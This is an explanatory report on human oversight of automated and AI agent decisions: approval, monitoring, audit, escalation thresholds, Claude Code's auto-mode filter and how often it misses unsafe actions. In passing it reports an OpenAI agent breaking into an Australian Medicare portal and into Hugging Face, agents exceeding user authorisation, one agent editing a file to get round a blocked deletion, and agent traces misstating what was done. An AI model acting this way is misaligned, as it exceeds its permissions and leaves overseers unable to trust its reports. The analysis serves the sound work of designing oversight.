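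Remote assistants can also give wrong advice. The Office of Senator Edward J. Markey cites a federal investigation into a Waymo car that relied on incorrect information from a remote assistant and passed a school bus with its stop sign extended. Yet every company assured the senator that its vehicles would ignore dangerous instructions. One case gives no error rate, but it shows that a car can break the law even when a person answers its request for help.

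### How programmers move from approval to monitoring

Users of coding agents can choose between approval and monitoring, and many move towards monitoring as they gain experience. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) examined usage records from Claude Code, which by default requires the user to approve each action. Users with fewer than 50 sessions turned on full automatic approval in roughly 20% of sessions, and this rose to over 40% by 750 sessions.

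Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in around 9% of turns compared with 5% for people with around ten sessions. (A turn lasts from when the agent starts working until it finishes, asks a question or is interrupted.) Anthropic's explanation is that new users check each action beforehand and so have little reason to interrupt, while experienced users let the agent run and step in when something needs attention.

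This is plausible, but many interruptions have nothing to do with catching errors. In 32% of interruptions, users supplied missing technical context or corrections, and some of this was information they had left out of the original request. In 17% the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much, and in 7% the user already had enough help to continue alone.

The median turn lasts about 45 seconds, so a user who looks away for a minute will often miss the whole turn and can only check the result. The longest 0.1% of turns grew from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes between October 2025 and January 2026, before declining somewhat. Watching one of those from start to finish would require the kind of sustained attention that Mackworth's subjects failed to maintain.

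Interviews suggest that few programmers watch so closely. Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026), in *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, interviewed 17 experienced developers in July and August 2025 and identified four forms of oversight work:

| Form of oversight | What the developer does | Nearest equivalent |
|---|---|---|
| A priori control | Sets limits and standing instructions before giving the agent a task | None, since it restricts what the agent can do |
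| Co-planning | Drafts a plan with the agent and splits the work into small tasks | Approval of a plan |
| Real-time monitoring | Follows the agent's actions and reasoning, and pauses or stops it | Monitoring |
| Post hoc review | Reads, tests and corrects the agent's output | Approval of a finished result, or audit if the code is already in use |

The developers discussed post hoc review the most and rarely monitored the agent in real time. Most never deliberately followed its reasoning as it worked. Dhanorkar and colleagues suspect this was because the developers assigned small tasks, which the agent finished quickly. The developers looked for indirect signs of trouble, such as an unusually long run, instead of watching constantly.

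They could not always fix the problems they noticed. Some found that an agent kept going wrong after a correction, and one of them had to stop it, rewrite the instructions and start again. The agent's explanation of its own reasoning was also unreliable. One developer estimated that it was wrong 10% of the time and sounded just as confident when it was wrong.

The interviews are compatible with the usage records, because a developer who ignores the agent until it has run for too long and then interrupts it would appear in Anthropic's data as an active supervisor. Neither source shows how common this is. Twelve of the 17 developers interviewed worked at the same company as the researchers, and agents have changed since then.

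Anthropic's usage data cannot show whether monitoring is safer than approval, because they do not include the errors that users miss. Two people could each interrupt 9% of turns, and one might catch every serious mistake while the other catches none. Anthropic acknowledges that experienced users may interrupt more because they attempt harder tasks, and that the default setting steers newcomers towards approval. People who stay for 750 sessions may also have differed from other users from the start.

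Software is a favourable case too, because programmers can test code before they release it. Anthropic expects the shift may be slower or take another form where checking the work takes as much expertise as doing it, as it often does in medicine or finance.

In data from other companies' agents running on Anthropic's models, people appeared to be involved in 87% of agent actions on the simplest tasks but only 67% on highly complex ones. Claude, Anthropic's AI model, classified the actions and sometimes identified a person where there was none, so both figures are upper estimates. If the pattern is real, there is less human oversight of the tasks where mistakes are probably hardest to spot.

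Anthropic argues that regulators should not require people to approve every action, because this would cause friction without necessarily making agents safer. Anthropic sells an agent and so has an interest in the question, but its data do support the claim that users abandon step-by-step approval when they can. Testing whether they catch as many errors afterwards would require a separate experiment that plants the same errors under approval and monitoring and compares how many errors people stop in time.

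### When software does the watching

An office can use software so that reviewers don't have to watch payments continuously. A screen, which is a rule or model that picks decisions for review, checks each payment as it goes out and raises an alarm when one looks wrong. The reviewer then works through the flagged cases.

A simple rule could flag any payment that matches an earlier one to the same supplier, for the same amount, within 90 days. It would flag the second payment for the chairs within seconds. The reviewer would need three minutes to examine the payment and two to reverse it, so the case could stay in the queue for almost 25 minutes and still be handled in time. How many alarms wait longer than that depends on how fast they arrive.

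This arrangement makes the reviewer dependent on the screen. A reviewer who sees only alarms cannot notice a problem that nobody thought to write a rule for, while someone skimming all the payments has at least a small chance of doing so. The reviewer may also take the absence of alarms as proof that all is well. A lower alarm threshold reduces the number of missed errors but gives the reviewer more correct payments to examine.

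Reviewers who answer alarms also start each case without having followed what led up to it. An alarm saves them time in noticing the error, but they lose that time looking up the payment history unless the alarm includes it.

Monitoring also depends on whether the alarm comes from the system under review or from a separate monitor. Waymo's cars request help themselves, and Claude Code stops to ask questions. Anthropic found that on the most complex tasks, Claude Code asked for clarification more than twice as often as on the simplest ones, and more often than users interrupted it. Such requests are useful when the agent can detect that it is unsure, though Anthropic cautions that Claude Code may not stop at the right moments. If a payment system classifies a duplicate invoice as an ordinary one, nothing prompts it to request help, but a separate monitor with access to the bank's records could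 still catch the error.

A system with more alarms still needs enough people to answer them. According to its letter to the senator, the robotaxi company Zoox tracks how busy its remote staff are and can handle a surge by calling in more people, moving requests to another centre or reducing the number of available robotaxis. The payments office could similarly slow its outgoing payments when alarms pile up. Suppliers would then wait for their money, as they do under approval, but only while the reviewers were behind.

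## How audit after the fact works

Under audit, the second payment for the office chairs goes out and nobody looks at it that day. If the office ever finds the error, it does so in six steps:

1. The software saves a record of the decision when it makes the payment.
2. Days or weeks later, the office draws a sample of past payments, and this one happens to be in it.
3. An auditor, the usual name for this kind of reviewer, judges the payment against a written standard and marks it wrong.
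4. The office counts the wrong payments in the sample and estimates the error rate among all payments.
5. Somebody traces why the system paid twice.
6. The office asks the supplier for its money back, corrects the system and searches for other payments with the same fault.

By then the 30-minute recall window has closed, so the refund depends on the supplier's cooperation.

### The record and the standard

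The record has to preserve the information the system had when it made the decision. An auditor who opens today's payment history will see both payments for the chairs, but cannot tell whether the first was already in the history when the system made the second. This matters because a system that ignored the first payment needs a different repair from one that never received a record of it. The office should also save the version of the model and its instructions, because either may have changed since.

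AI agents usually produce their own record, called a trace, which lists their steps with explanations and screenshots, but the trace can be wrong. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) describes a person who used an agent to order a pizza with garlic puffs and fries. The trace listed three items added to the cart, and the person believed it, but the browser showed only two. Auditors therefore need the bank's records too, just as reviewers do at an approval gate.

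In practice, people adjust their standards as they go. Another participant asked the agent for every tuna appetiser on a recipe site, noticed that it had found five of the six, and decided that this was "probably good enough". An auditor could do the same in the payments office, even though the standard there seems simple (a payment is wrong if the office did not owe the money). The measured error rate would then fall without any improvement in the system.

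It helps to write the standard down first and to have two auditors judge some of the same cases, though they may still disagree. Sun, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *What Did the Agent Actually Do?*, had people review 100 coding sessions to decide which of the agent's decisions most needed the user's attention. After a double review, the reviewers agreed on 93. Payments are easier to judge, but if the error rate is 1%, disputes over even a few cases in a hundred would make the estimate useless.

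### Which payments to examine

Suppose the auditors can examine 300 of the day's 10,000 payments. Suppose also that 1,000 payments go to new suppliers, of which 40 are wrong, and 9,000 go to established suppliers, of which 60 are wrong. The number of errors in the sample depends on how the office picks it:

| Design | Payments in the sample | Expected errors in the sample |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 300, each payment having the same chance | 3 |
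| Stratified | 150 to new suppliers and 150 to established ones | 7 |
| Risk-weighted | The 300 that a screen scores as most suspicious | 50, if the screen ranks half of all errors that high |

A stratified sample draws separately from each group, so a small group gets enough cases for its own estimate. To estimate the overall error rate, the office has to weight each group's rate by its share of payments, which gives the correct figure of 1%. The unweighted rate, seven errors in 300, is 2.3% because new suppliers make up half of the sample but only a tenth of the payments. In this example the overall estimate is slightly less precise than one from a random sample, but the office learns more about new suppliers.

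A risk-weighted sample favours payments that look suspicious, and it finds by far the most errors per hour of work. The table shows an extreme version, in which the auditors take only the highest scores. If the screen rates the second payment for the chairs as ordinary, the auditors will never select it, however many months they continue. The office also can't estimate its overall error rate, because the auditors haven't checked the other 9,700 payments.

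An audit always needs some random cases, because only they can show what the risk screen misses. Every payment has a chance of being picked, whether or not anyone thought it suspicious. Random selection also keeps staff, or the AI system, from learning which payments escape examination. The office might pick 200 payments by risk and 100 at random each day, which would give it a random sample of 300 after three days.

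### What 300 cases can show

The following calculations assume that auditors find every error in the sample.

Suppose a random sample of 300 cases contains no errors. If the true error rate is *p*, the chance of this is (1 − *p*)³⁰⁰, which is 4.9% at a rate of 1% and smaller at higher rates. The office can therefore say with 95% confidence that the rate is no higher than about 1%. A shortcut for estimating this limit when a sample contains no errors, known as the rule of three, is to divide three by the number of cases sampled. The system may still be making errors. At an error rate of 0.5%, which is 50 wrong payments a day, 22% of such samples would contain none.

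Measuring the rate takes more cases than bounding it. To estimate a rate *p* to within a margin *d* with 95% confidence, the office needs roughly

*n* = 1.96² × *p*(1 − *p*) ÷ *d*²

cases. For a rate of 1% and a margin of half a percentage point, this comes to 1,521, or about five days' work at 300 cases a day. Halving the margin to a quarter of a point would take four times as many. The total number of payments hardly matters, so an office with ten million payments would need about the same sample. This is the main reason audit can cope with volumes that would overwhelm approval.

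An office that audits every day can also watch for changes in the error rate. For example, it might examine 300 random payments a day and raise an alarm if seven or more are wrong. If the error rate is normally 1%, it expects to find three errors a day. If the rate rises to 3%, it expects nine, and the chance of finding at least seven is just under 80%. The chance of missing the rise two days in a row is only 4%. When the error rate is normal, the alarm still goes off by chance on 3.3% of days, or about one working day in 30.

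An alarm set at six errors would catch the rise on the first day 89% of the time, but it would also go off falsely on 8% of ordinary days. Smaller changes are hard to catch at either setting. Even a first-day alarm comes after 200 extra wrong payments have gone out.

### What imperfect auditors change

All these results get worse if auditors catch only 80% of errors, as a fresh reviewer does. An auditor who finds no errors in 300 cases can then conclude only that the error rate is below 1.24%. In a sample of 1,500 cases with 15 errors, auditors will find 12 on average and report a rate of 0.8% instead of 1%. A larger sample will make the office more certain of the wrong figure without correcting it.

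If the office has measured the catch rate with planted errors, it can divide the reported error rate by that catch rate, here 0.8, to recover the true rate. It then needs about 1,900 cases for the same precision.

Missed errors also weaken the daily alarm:

| Chance of an alarm at seven errors | Error rate 1% | Error rate 2% | Error rate 3% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Auditors find every error | 3.3% | 39% | 80% |
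| Auditors find 80% of errors | 1.1% | 21% | 58% |

Lowering the alarm threshold to six errors recovers some of the loss. Auditors who catch 80% of errors would then notice the rise to 3% on the first day 73% of the time, and would have false alarms on 3.5% of ordinary days.

Auditors can also mark correct payments as wrong. Because almost all payments are correct, even a low rate of these mistakes has a large effect. If auditors catch 80% of errors but also mark 1% of correct payments as wrong, the alarm at seven will go off on 29% of ordinary days. Fixing this takes little work, since a second auditor needs to check only the handful of marked payments. Missed errors are harder to fix because they are among the 290 or so payments that passed, which nobody has a reason to check again.

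### How well people read an agent's record

An AI agent's trace can run to hundreds of steps, whereas the record of an invoice fits on a page. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues ran three studies to test how well people find errors in such traces. Each study had 12 participants, all employees of a large technology company, and used Magentic-UI, an agent that operates a web browser.

In the first study, participants ran the agent themselves on three tasks at once. One was to work out how much a family would save by buying annual passes to the Seattle Aquarium. Ten of the 12 completed attempts at this task ended with a wrong answer. In six attempts, the agent could not find the youth price and estimated it, which was the most common fault. Three of the six participants noticed, but none got the correct answer. Participants also complained that the trace was long and repetitive, and several doubted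 the agent's actions but decided not to check them.

The second study was closer to an audit. Participants imagined returning to a task the agent had already finished, and judged whether its answer was correct. They used three kinds of summary. They recognized 39% of the wrong answers as wrong with a flowchart of the agent's steps, 52% with a text that linked each claim to screenshots, and 65% with a checklist of the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. The tasks differed between the summaries, so the comparison is rough. But participants who accepted a wrong answer often said the agent's process looked reasonable, and a flowchart shows the process while hiding mistakes in the individual steps.

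For the third study, the researchers built the checklist into the full trace and compared this new interface with the original one. Twelve new participants each judged four answers with each interface, and half of the answers were wrong. Participants took an average of 230 seconds to recognise a wrong answer with the new interface, down from 271 with the original. Overall accuracy rose only slightly, from 72.9% to 77.1%, or two more correct judgements out of 48. When participants missed an error, they were more confident with the new interface than with the original, at 4.8 compared with 3.6 on a seven-point scale.

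The figures Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues report imply that participants recognised 13 of the 24 wrong answers with each interface. The whole improvement came from rejecting two fewer correct answers. This is discouraging evidence about error finding, although 12 participants are too few to rule out a modest benefit. Participants may have been more confident because the checklist followed the agent's own account, so a requirement the agent wrongly reported as met appeared with a green check mark.

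Thirteen out of 24 is a catch rate of 54%. If the payments office's auditors had the same catch rate, its alarm would go off on the first day of a rise to 3% only about 22% of the time. Auditors who specialise in payments should do better with invoices than these participants did with web searches, but the office would have to test them to know.

### Finding the choices that matter in a long record

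Software can also point the auditor to the part of the record that matters. Sun and colleagues studied "consequential decisions", which are choices an agent makes alone that affect the goal or the meaning of the result. In one case, OpenAI's Codex had to choose the best setting for a classifier, but the plan did not define "best". Without asking the user, Codex picked a setting that raised accuracy from 70% to 80% but cut the share of true cases the classifier found from 100% to 33%. A reader of the final report could easily mistake that choice for a technical detail.

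The researchers tested eight AI models, rather than people, as readers of such records. In the test most like an audit, they used 100 real coding sessions in which the user later objected to something the agent had done. Each model received the record up to the objection and had to identify, with evidence, the decision the user most needed to confirm. Working from the raw record, the models cited at least one correct piece of evidence in 34% to 55% of sessions.

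The task was harder with longer records. Averaged over three of the models, the share fell from 66.7% in the shortest third of the records to 42.2% in the longest. When Sun and colleagues used a program to group each request with the agent's actions and reply, the share for the longest records rose to 53%. Length may not be the only reason these records were harder, since the researchers compared different sessions instead of shortening the same ones.

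Passing automated tests offers little reassurance here. For another part of the study, the researchers made 500 changes to what various programs did, and every program still passed its existing tests, so an auditor who relied only on those tests would have approved all 500 changes. One kind of change would replace an exact comparison of answers with a looser one, so that a score no longer measures what its name suggests.

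False alarms are another problem. Sun and colleagues gave three models 50 sessions that contained a decision worth raising and 50 that did not. GPT-5.6 Luna, one of OpenAI's models, raised a concern in 90% of the first group and 88% of the second, so its warnings barely distinguished the two. GLM-5.3 was more selective, raising concerns in 46% and 36%, and with the grouped record it improved to 54% and 16%. It would still miss almost half of the decisions worth raising, which is another reason to keep some random cases in the sample.

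The grouped record also helped in a small trial of five research tasks, where Codex disclosed the key problem only when the researchers added a review step based on that record. But they ran each task just once with the step and once without it, and nobody has shown that human auditors would find more errors with this help. Experience with Magentic-UI suggests that auditors might find errors faster without finding more of them.

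### Single errors and patterns

Audit can almost never save a particular payment. A random sample of 3% contains, on average, 3% of the errors, so in the payments office, even perfect auditors who examine 300 payments a day will find only about three of the 100 wrong ones. The second payment for the chairs has a 3% chance of selection, and even if it is selected, nobody will look at it before the recall window closes.

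Audit is much better at finding errors with a common cause. Suppose 30 of the day's 100 errors happen because the system treats "Invoice 104" and "Invoice-104" as different invoices. With a random daily sample of 300, the chance of catching at least one of these errors is 60% on the first day and about 99% within five days. Once an auditor finds one and somebody traces the cause, the office can search its records for all the others, including those from before the audits began. One case in the sample could lead to hundreds of refunds, and correcting the fault would prevent 30 errors a day.

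This benefit depends on the last two steps. If the office only reclaims the 500 dollars for the payment in the sample, the fault will produce another 30 errors tomorrow. After a repair, the office should also draw a new random sample, because the repair may have failed or introduced a different error.

### Complaints, appeals and people who never appeal

People affected by a decision may notice an error long before an auditor does, and repeated complaints about the same thing are a good reason to start an audit. A supplier whose payment never arrives will call the office within days, but one who is paid twice has little reason to call. Every error in the running example is an overpayment, so complaints would reveal hardly any of them.

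People who lose by a decision often stay silent too. Some don't know about the decision, or learn of it after the deadline for an appeal. Others don't have the time, or assume that the computer is right. Cigna expected only 5% of patients to appeal its denials. An office may treat a lack of appeals as a sign of accuracy when the real reason is that appealing is hard.

Michigan's unemployment agency shows both the value and the limits of appeals. From 2013 to 2015, its computer system, MiDAS, accused people of benefit fraud. Lawyers noticed a huge spike in appeals, according to a document on file with the Maryland General Assembly. Open Minds' *Michigan's Automated Unemployment Claims System Wrongly Accused At Least 20,000 Of Fraud* (2017) reported that a state auditor's review found only 8% of appealed fraud findings were upheld. The auditor also found that in 2014 the agency had not properly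 notified the people it accused, so they could not appeal in time.

The 8% figure alone does not give the error rate for everyone, because people who know they are innocent are probably more likely to appeal. Other figures differ because they cover different cases. A state review of part of the caseload found 93% of fraud findings wrong, while the document in Maryland gives 85% for 40,195 cases that the algorithm decided alone. In a later review of about 28,000 cases from the same years, the agency had reversed 47.5% of those it re-examined in 2017, according to the State of Michigan's *Unemployment Insurance Agency making progress in reviewing insurance fraud determinations* (2017). A random sample of all the accusations in late 2013 would have given a single, usable estimate, and at any of these rates a few dozen cases would have exposed the problem.

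### Two late discoveries

MiDAS began accusing people of fraud in October 2013 and had flagged 53,633 cases by mid-2015, according to Michigan Public's *State review* (2016). In August 2015, the agency stopped letting the system decide fraud cases by itself. Records obtained by the *Detroit Free Press* and described in Government Technology suggest that officials should have known of a fault in the system's data more than a year earlier. Claimants had their case in court by the end of 2015.

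The state auditor's findings on appeals and notices followed in February and April 2016, and the review with the 93% figure became public that December. The state announced a $20 million settlement in October 2022, seven years after the lawsuit began (State of Michigan, 2022). A judge gave final approval 15 months later (Bridge Michigan, *Michigan judge approves $20 million settlement for jobless claimants falsely accused*, 2024). About 40,000 people were wrongly accused, according to the University of Michigan's Ford School (2024).

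The second case took months instead of years. In June 2026 an OpenAI agent reached non-public files on a website that publishes statistics about Medicare, Australia's public health insurance. OpenAI was running the model internally for training and evaluation, and had given it a question about medical spending to research. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs most of the timeline from documents tabled in the Australian parliament, with dates in Australian time:

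- **19 June:** The agent gets into the Medicare statistics portal and retrieves public and non-public data.
- **July:** After its agents break into Hugging Face, a US technology company, OpenAI starts to review earlier training and evaluation runs for other affected organisations.
- **12 August:** By this date, 54 days after the access, OpenAI's security team has documented the Medicare incident.
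- **10 September:** OpenAI emails Services Australia, the agency that runs the portal, at an address for security tips from the public. The email reports no evidence that the model accessed patient records or credentials.
- **11 September:** Staff find the email in a daily check of the inbox, almost 36 hours after it arrived.
- **15 September:** The agency confirms the vulnerability and takes the portal offline, 88 days after the access.
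- **19 September:** The prime minister's office learns of the incident.
- **24 September:** The incident is public. Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026) reports that an investigation will also examine why government systems did not detect the breach.
- **28 September:** OpenAI apologises in OpenAI's *How we will do better for Australia* (2026). Its account now includes credentials among the things the model retrieved, though not individual patient records, according to IT-Online's *OpenAI promises to do better after Australian breaches* (2026).
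- **6 October:** An OpenAI executive tells a parliamentary inquiry that the company is reviewing its agents' tests back to November 2025, as The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare* (2026) reports.

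## Choosing which decisions go to a person

The payments office would need 62.5 reviewers to examine all 10,000 payments a day. It can employ fewer if a screen picks the payments they see, and approval and monitoring can use the same screen. Under approval, a flagged payment waits for a reviewer. Under monitoring, it goes out and an alarm alerts a reviewer. Payments that the screen passes go out without anyone looking at them, even under approval, so only the office's audits can find errors among them.

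The simplest screens are fixed rules, such as flagging every payment above 10,000 dollars. Others estimate the chance that a payment is wrong, or use the AI system's confidence score for its decision. The office still has to decide how high that chance must be before a person checks the payment.

### When a review is worth its cost

Suppose a payment has a chance *p* of being wrong, a wrong payment loses *L* dollars, a review costs *r* dollars and reviewers have a catch rate of *c*. Without a review, the office expects to lose *p* × *L*. With one, it pays *r* and still loses *L* whenever the payment is wrong and the reviewer misses it, which comes to *r* + *p* × (1 − *c*) × *L*. The review is the cheaper option when

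*p* × *c* × *L* > *r*

The office should therefore escalate a payment if its chance of error is above *r* ÷ (*c* × *L*). With a 2-dollar review, a 500-dollar loss and a catch rate of 80%, this threshold is 0.5%. It rises when reviewers catch less:

| Catch rate | Who achieved it | Escalate above |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | The fresh reviewer assumed in the payments office | 0.5% |
| 54% | People checking the answers of a web-browsing agent | 0.7% |
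| 39% | Programmers looking for hidden errors in an agent's code | 1.0% |
| 13.6% | Paid testers shown a dangerous command, in Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) | 2.9% |

It makes sense to send fewer cases to worse reviewers. A reviewer who misses most errors saves little money per case, so the wage is justified only for checking the most suspicious payments.

The average payment in the office has a 1% chance of being wrong. If reviewers catch 80% of errors, even an average payment is worth reviewing, because the office spends 2 dollars to save an average of 4. If they catch only 39%, the review saves 1.95 dollars, slightly less than it costs. The office therefore needs a screen either because it can't hire 62.5 reviewers or because the reviewers it hires won't stay alert.

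The threshold also falls as the payment grows. With a fresh reviewer, it is one in four for a 10-dollar payment and one in 20,000 for a 50,000-dollar payment, so the office should review practically all payments of the larger size. This is a good argument for the crude rule of flagging large payments even when nothing else about them looks suspicious.

Under monitoring, if reviewers can reverse only half of the wrong payments they catch, the threshold doubles to 1%. The formula also leaves out the harm from delaying or wrongly refusing a correct payment. Including that harm would raise the threshold further.

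### Rare errors and false alarms

When only 1% of payments are wrong, a screen that flags 90% of wrong payments and 5% of correct ones sends reviewers mostly false alarms. Out of 10,000 payments a day, it flags 90 of the 100 wrong ones and 495 of the 9,900 correct ones, so about 85% of the 585 cases reviewers get are false alarms.

As the AI system improves, a smaller share of the flagged cases are errors. If 0.1% of payments were wrong, the same screen would flag about 509 cases, but only nine would be errors, and reviewers would find nothing wrong in the other 98%.

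The office can have a high share of false alarms without reviewing too much. The 585 reviews cost 1,170 dollars and, at a catch rate of 80%, find 72 errors worth 36,000 dollars. The ten errors that the screen passes are a bigger problem than the false alarms, because even careful reviewers won't find them.

Over-escalation means sending reviewers cases that cost more to review than the review can be expected to save. Suppose the office loosens its screen so that it flags 95% of wrong payments but also 20% of correct ones. Reviewers now get 2,075 cases. The 1,490 extra cases contain five errors, or 0.34%, below the threshold of 0.5%. Reviewing them costs 2,980 dollars and saves 2,000. A manager who looked only at the error rate across all flagged cases would not notice, because it is still 4.6%, well above the threshold.

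The extra cases may do more harm by tiring the reviewers. If their catch rate falls from 80% to 75%, they will find 71 of the 95 flagged errors, fewer than the 72 they found before the office loosened the screen.

### When the system's stated confidence is wrong

The escalation rule needs an estimate of the chance of error for each payment, and the easiest source is the AI system's own stated confidence. That figure is well calibrated if about 1% of the payments with a stated 1% chance of error turn out to be wrong.

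Suppose the system estimates a 0.2% chance of error for each of 4,000 payments that day. This is below the threshold, so nobody reviews them. If the true rate is 1%, they contain 40 errors instead of the expected eight, and reviewing them would have cost $8,000 and saved $16,000. The office also loses money when the system is underconfident. If the system had estimated 1% when the true rate was 0.1%, the office would have spent $8,000 on reviews to save $1,600.

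A system is likely to be wrongly confident about the second payment for the office chairs, because only the payment history would give it any reason for doubt.

To test calibration, an office can group its randomly audited payments by stated confidence and count the errors in each group. By the rule of three, showing that a group's error rate is below 0.5% requires about 600 audited payments with no errors.

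Conformal prediction sets cut-offs from past results instead of assuming that the software's stated confidence is accurate. The office collects payments that auditors have already judged, and chooses a cut-off that the true answer meets in at least 90% of them. For each new payment, the software lists the answers that meet the cut-off, which may be "correct", "wrong", both or neither. If the list has exactly one answer, the software acts on it. Otherwise, a person decides. As long as new payments resemble the old ones, the list will include the true answer at least 90% of the time.

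That guarantee is an average, so it can hold even if the list misses every rare error. A list that always contained only "correct" would be right for 99% of the office's payments and would never flag an error. The remedy is to set a separate cut-off for each answer. *Cost-Sensitive Conformal Prediction* (Singh, Srikantha and Lakhanpal, 2026) tested single and separate cut-offs on 15 datasets from fields such as credit, fraud and medicine. In the rarer class, the list included the true answer for 30.5% of cases with a single cut-off and 92.2% with separate cut-offs.

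But the software abstained on 38.3% of cases instead of 12.5%, which would mean 3,830 reviews a day in the payments office. Singh and colleagues calculate that a version of the method tuned to costs still saves money if people get fewer than 18% of the deferred cases wrong. The programmers who left 61% of hidden errors in place would probably not meet that condition.

### Inside Claude Code's auto mode

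Auto mode, a setting in Claude Code, is a screen that does most of the reviewer's work itself. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes the first version, from 2026, which handles each action as follows:

1. An allowlist lets through actions that cannot change anything, such as reading or searching files, along with specific actions that the user has always allowed. Auto mode suspends any user rule broad enough to permit almost any command.
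2. Edits to files inside the project also go ahead, because programmers can inspect them later in the project's version history.
3. Everything else, including shell commands and web requests, goes to a fast filter. This is an AI model that answers only "block" or "allow", with instructions to block when in doubt.
4. If the filter blocks the action, the model examines the same material again, this time reasoning step by step, and makes the final decision.
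5. A blocked action goes back to the agent with the reason, and the agent looks for a safer way. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, the agent stops and a person takes over.

The model receives the user's messages and the agent's commands, but not the agent's explanations or the results of earlier commands. This prevents the agent's explanations from leading the model to a bad decision, and keeps out hostile instructions hidden in a web page. The disadvantage is that if the agent tries to cancel "job abc123", the model can't determine whether the agent looked up that name or made it up.

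Anthropic tested the two stages on real actions by its staff's agents and on synthetic attempts to leak data. An action is "overeager" if the agent was trying to help but went beyond what the user had authorised.

| Test | Fast filter alone | Both stages |
|---|---|---|
| False alarms among 10,000 real actions | 8.5% | 0.4% |
| Misses among 52 real overeager actions | 6.6% | 17% |
| Misses among 1,000 synthetic data leaks | 1.8% | 5.7% |

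The second stage removes nearly all the false alarms but lets more dangerous actions through. Whether it is worthwhile depends on who would otherwise handle the alarms. If a screen in the payments office had the same rates, the fast filter would flag about 935 payments a day, including 93 errors. The second stage would reduce this to 123 payments, including 83 errors. The 812 payments it drops would include about ten errors, or 1.3%. An office with fresh reviewers should review those payments, because 1.3% is above its threshold of 0.5%. If the reviewers catch only 13.6% of errors, the threshold rises to 2.9% and the office should drop them.

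In Claude Code, a false alarm usually means one more attempt by the agent rather than three minutes of a person's time. Auto mode can therefore tolerate more false alarms than the payments office can, although too many would still slow the work down.

The 17% is based on only 52 actions, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 9% to 30%. An employee had refused each of these actions or somebody had flagged it later, so the sample excludes overeager actions that nobody noticed.

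In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the model correctly classed the action as dangerous but wrongly classed it as one the user had consented to. For example, a user who asks an agent to "clean up" a proposed code change has not agreed to let the agent overwrite the project's history. Anthropic considers auto mode a big improvement for people who had turned off all permission requests, but "arguably a regression" for people who carefully approve every action.

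Ji, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Permission Gate*, ran auto mode on 128 deliberately ambiguous requests and found that it let through 81.0% of the agent's unsafe actions. This rate is much higher than the 17% in Anthropic's test, partly because their test was harder. Anthropic took its examples from ordinary work, whereas Ji, Li and colleagues placed permitted and forbidden targets side by side, such as two jobs with nearly identical names. They caution against comparing the two rates directly.

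The other reason is that 93 of the 253 actions in the test were file edits inside the project, which auto mode allows without checking. When the agent could not find the usual command for deleting stored files, it often edited the file that listed them instead. Such edits account for 51 of the 115 misses. But auto mode also missed 70.3% of the unsafe actions that did reach the model, so the exemption for file edits explains only part of the result.

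The test used one AI model as the agent and another to label the agent's actions as safe or unsafe. A person checked 50 of the labels and agreed with 44. Ji and colleagues found that changing the other six would hardly affect the result.

A screen can also fail because a command's text does not show what it will do. *Shall We Approve?* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a routine cleanup command that deletes temporary files in one project but source code in another with different settings. The paper's screen runs each command in an isolated copy of the project, and an AI model then judges the effects. If the model blocks the command, the software restores the earlier state.

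Agents using this screen caused harm in 7.8% of 102 tasks with harmful behaviour hidden inside a tool, compared with at least 35.3% for each of six existing systems. The screen blocked only 1.0% of otherwise identical tasks with a harmless tool. Wu and colleagues built this test themselves. Their method works only for effects that software can undo, so the isolated copy has no internet access. The payments office could do something similar by first entering each payment in a copy of its accounts. The chairs would appear twice there, which a screen that reads only the invoice could not detect.

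Anthropic has since changed auto mode to give the model more context, such as whether code is going to a public or private destination. Anthropic reports that the model's miss rate in tests with synthetic attacks fell from 12% to 7%, but warns that this is not the miss rate in ordinary use. In August 2026 Anthropic began making auto mode the default on several plans, and the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026) lists it as the starting mode on every plan from version 2.1.283. Many users will therefore use auto mode without having chosen it. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

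### A screen tested on patients

MASAI, a randomised trial in Sweden's breast cancer screening programme, measured what happened to people after an AI system had sorted their mammograms. Normally two radiologists read every mammogram. In the trial's AI group, the system first gave each one a score from 1 to 10. One radiologist read those scoring up to 9, and two read those scoring 10, according to *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model*. Lund University, whose researchers led the trial, says the system also marked suspicious areas for the radiologists.

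The final results appeared in *The Lancet* in January 2026, in a paper by Gommers, Hernström and colleagues (2026), *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*. The main measure was the number of interval cancers, which doctors diagnose after a clear screening result and before the next routine test. NDTV's *AI-Supported Mammography More Effective Than Standard Screenings For Breast Cancer* gives the counts after two years:

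| | AI-supported reading | Two radiologists |
|---|---|---|
| Women | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Cancers found at screening | 338 | 262 |
| Interval cancers | 82 | 93 |
| Share of cancers found at screening | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| False positives | 1.5% | 1.4% |

The radiologists' reading workload fell by 44%. Interval cancers fell by 12%, but the difference was 11 cases and could easily be due to chance. An expert panel's paper, *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening*, notes that it was not statistically significant. The researchers had designed the trial to show that AI-supported reading was no worse than standard reading, and it did.

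Screening found 76 more cancers in the AI group, but that group had only 11 fewer interval cancers. Most of the additional cancers would therefore probably not have been diagnosed within two years otherwise. Some may never have caused harm, but the expert panel considers a benefit more likely because most were small, invasive tumours that had not spread to the lymph nodes.

MASAI is good evidence that a screen can reduce review work without letting more errors through. It is much weaker evidence for leaving cases unreviewed, because a radiologist still read every mammogram. In the AI group, the system both sorted the mammograms and marked suspicious areas, so the trial can't separate the effects of the two. The Straits Times' *AI screening helps catch aggressive breast cancers earlier, Swedish trial finds* adds that the trial used one AI system, one type of mammography machine and mostly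 experienced radiologists, and that a cost analysis was still under way.

Most callbacks were false alarms, even though the false positive rate was low. *Augmentation or erosion?* summarises an interim analysis of the first 80,033 women, in which doctors called back 2.2% of the AI group and found cancer in 0.61% of the group. About seven in ten of the women called back did not have cancer. Missing a cancer is much worse than doing another examination, so this is not necessarily over-escalation.

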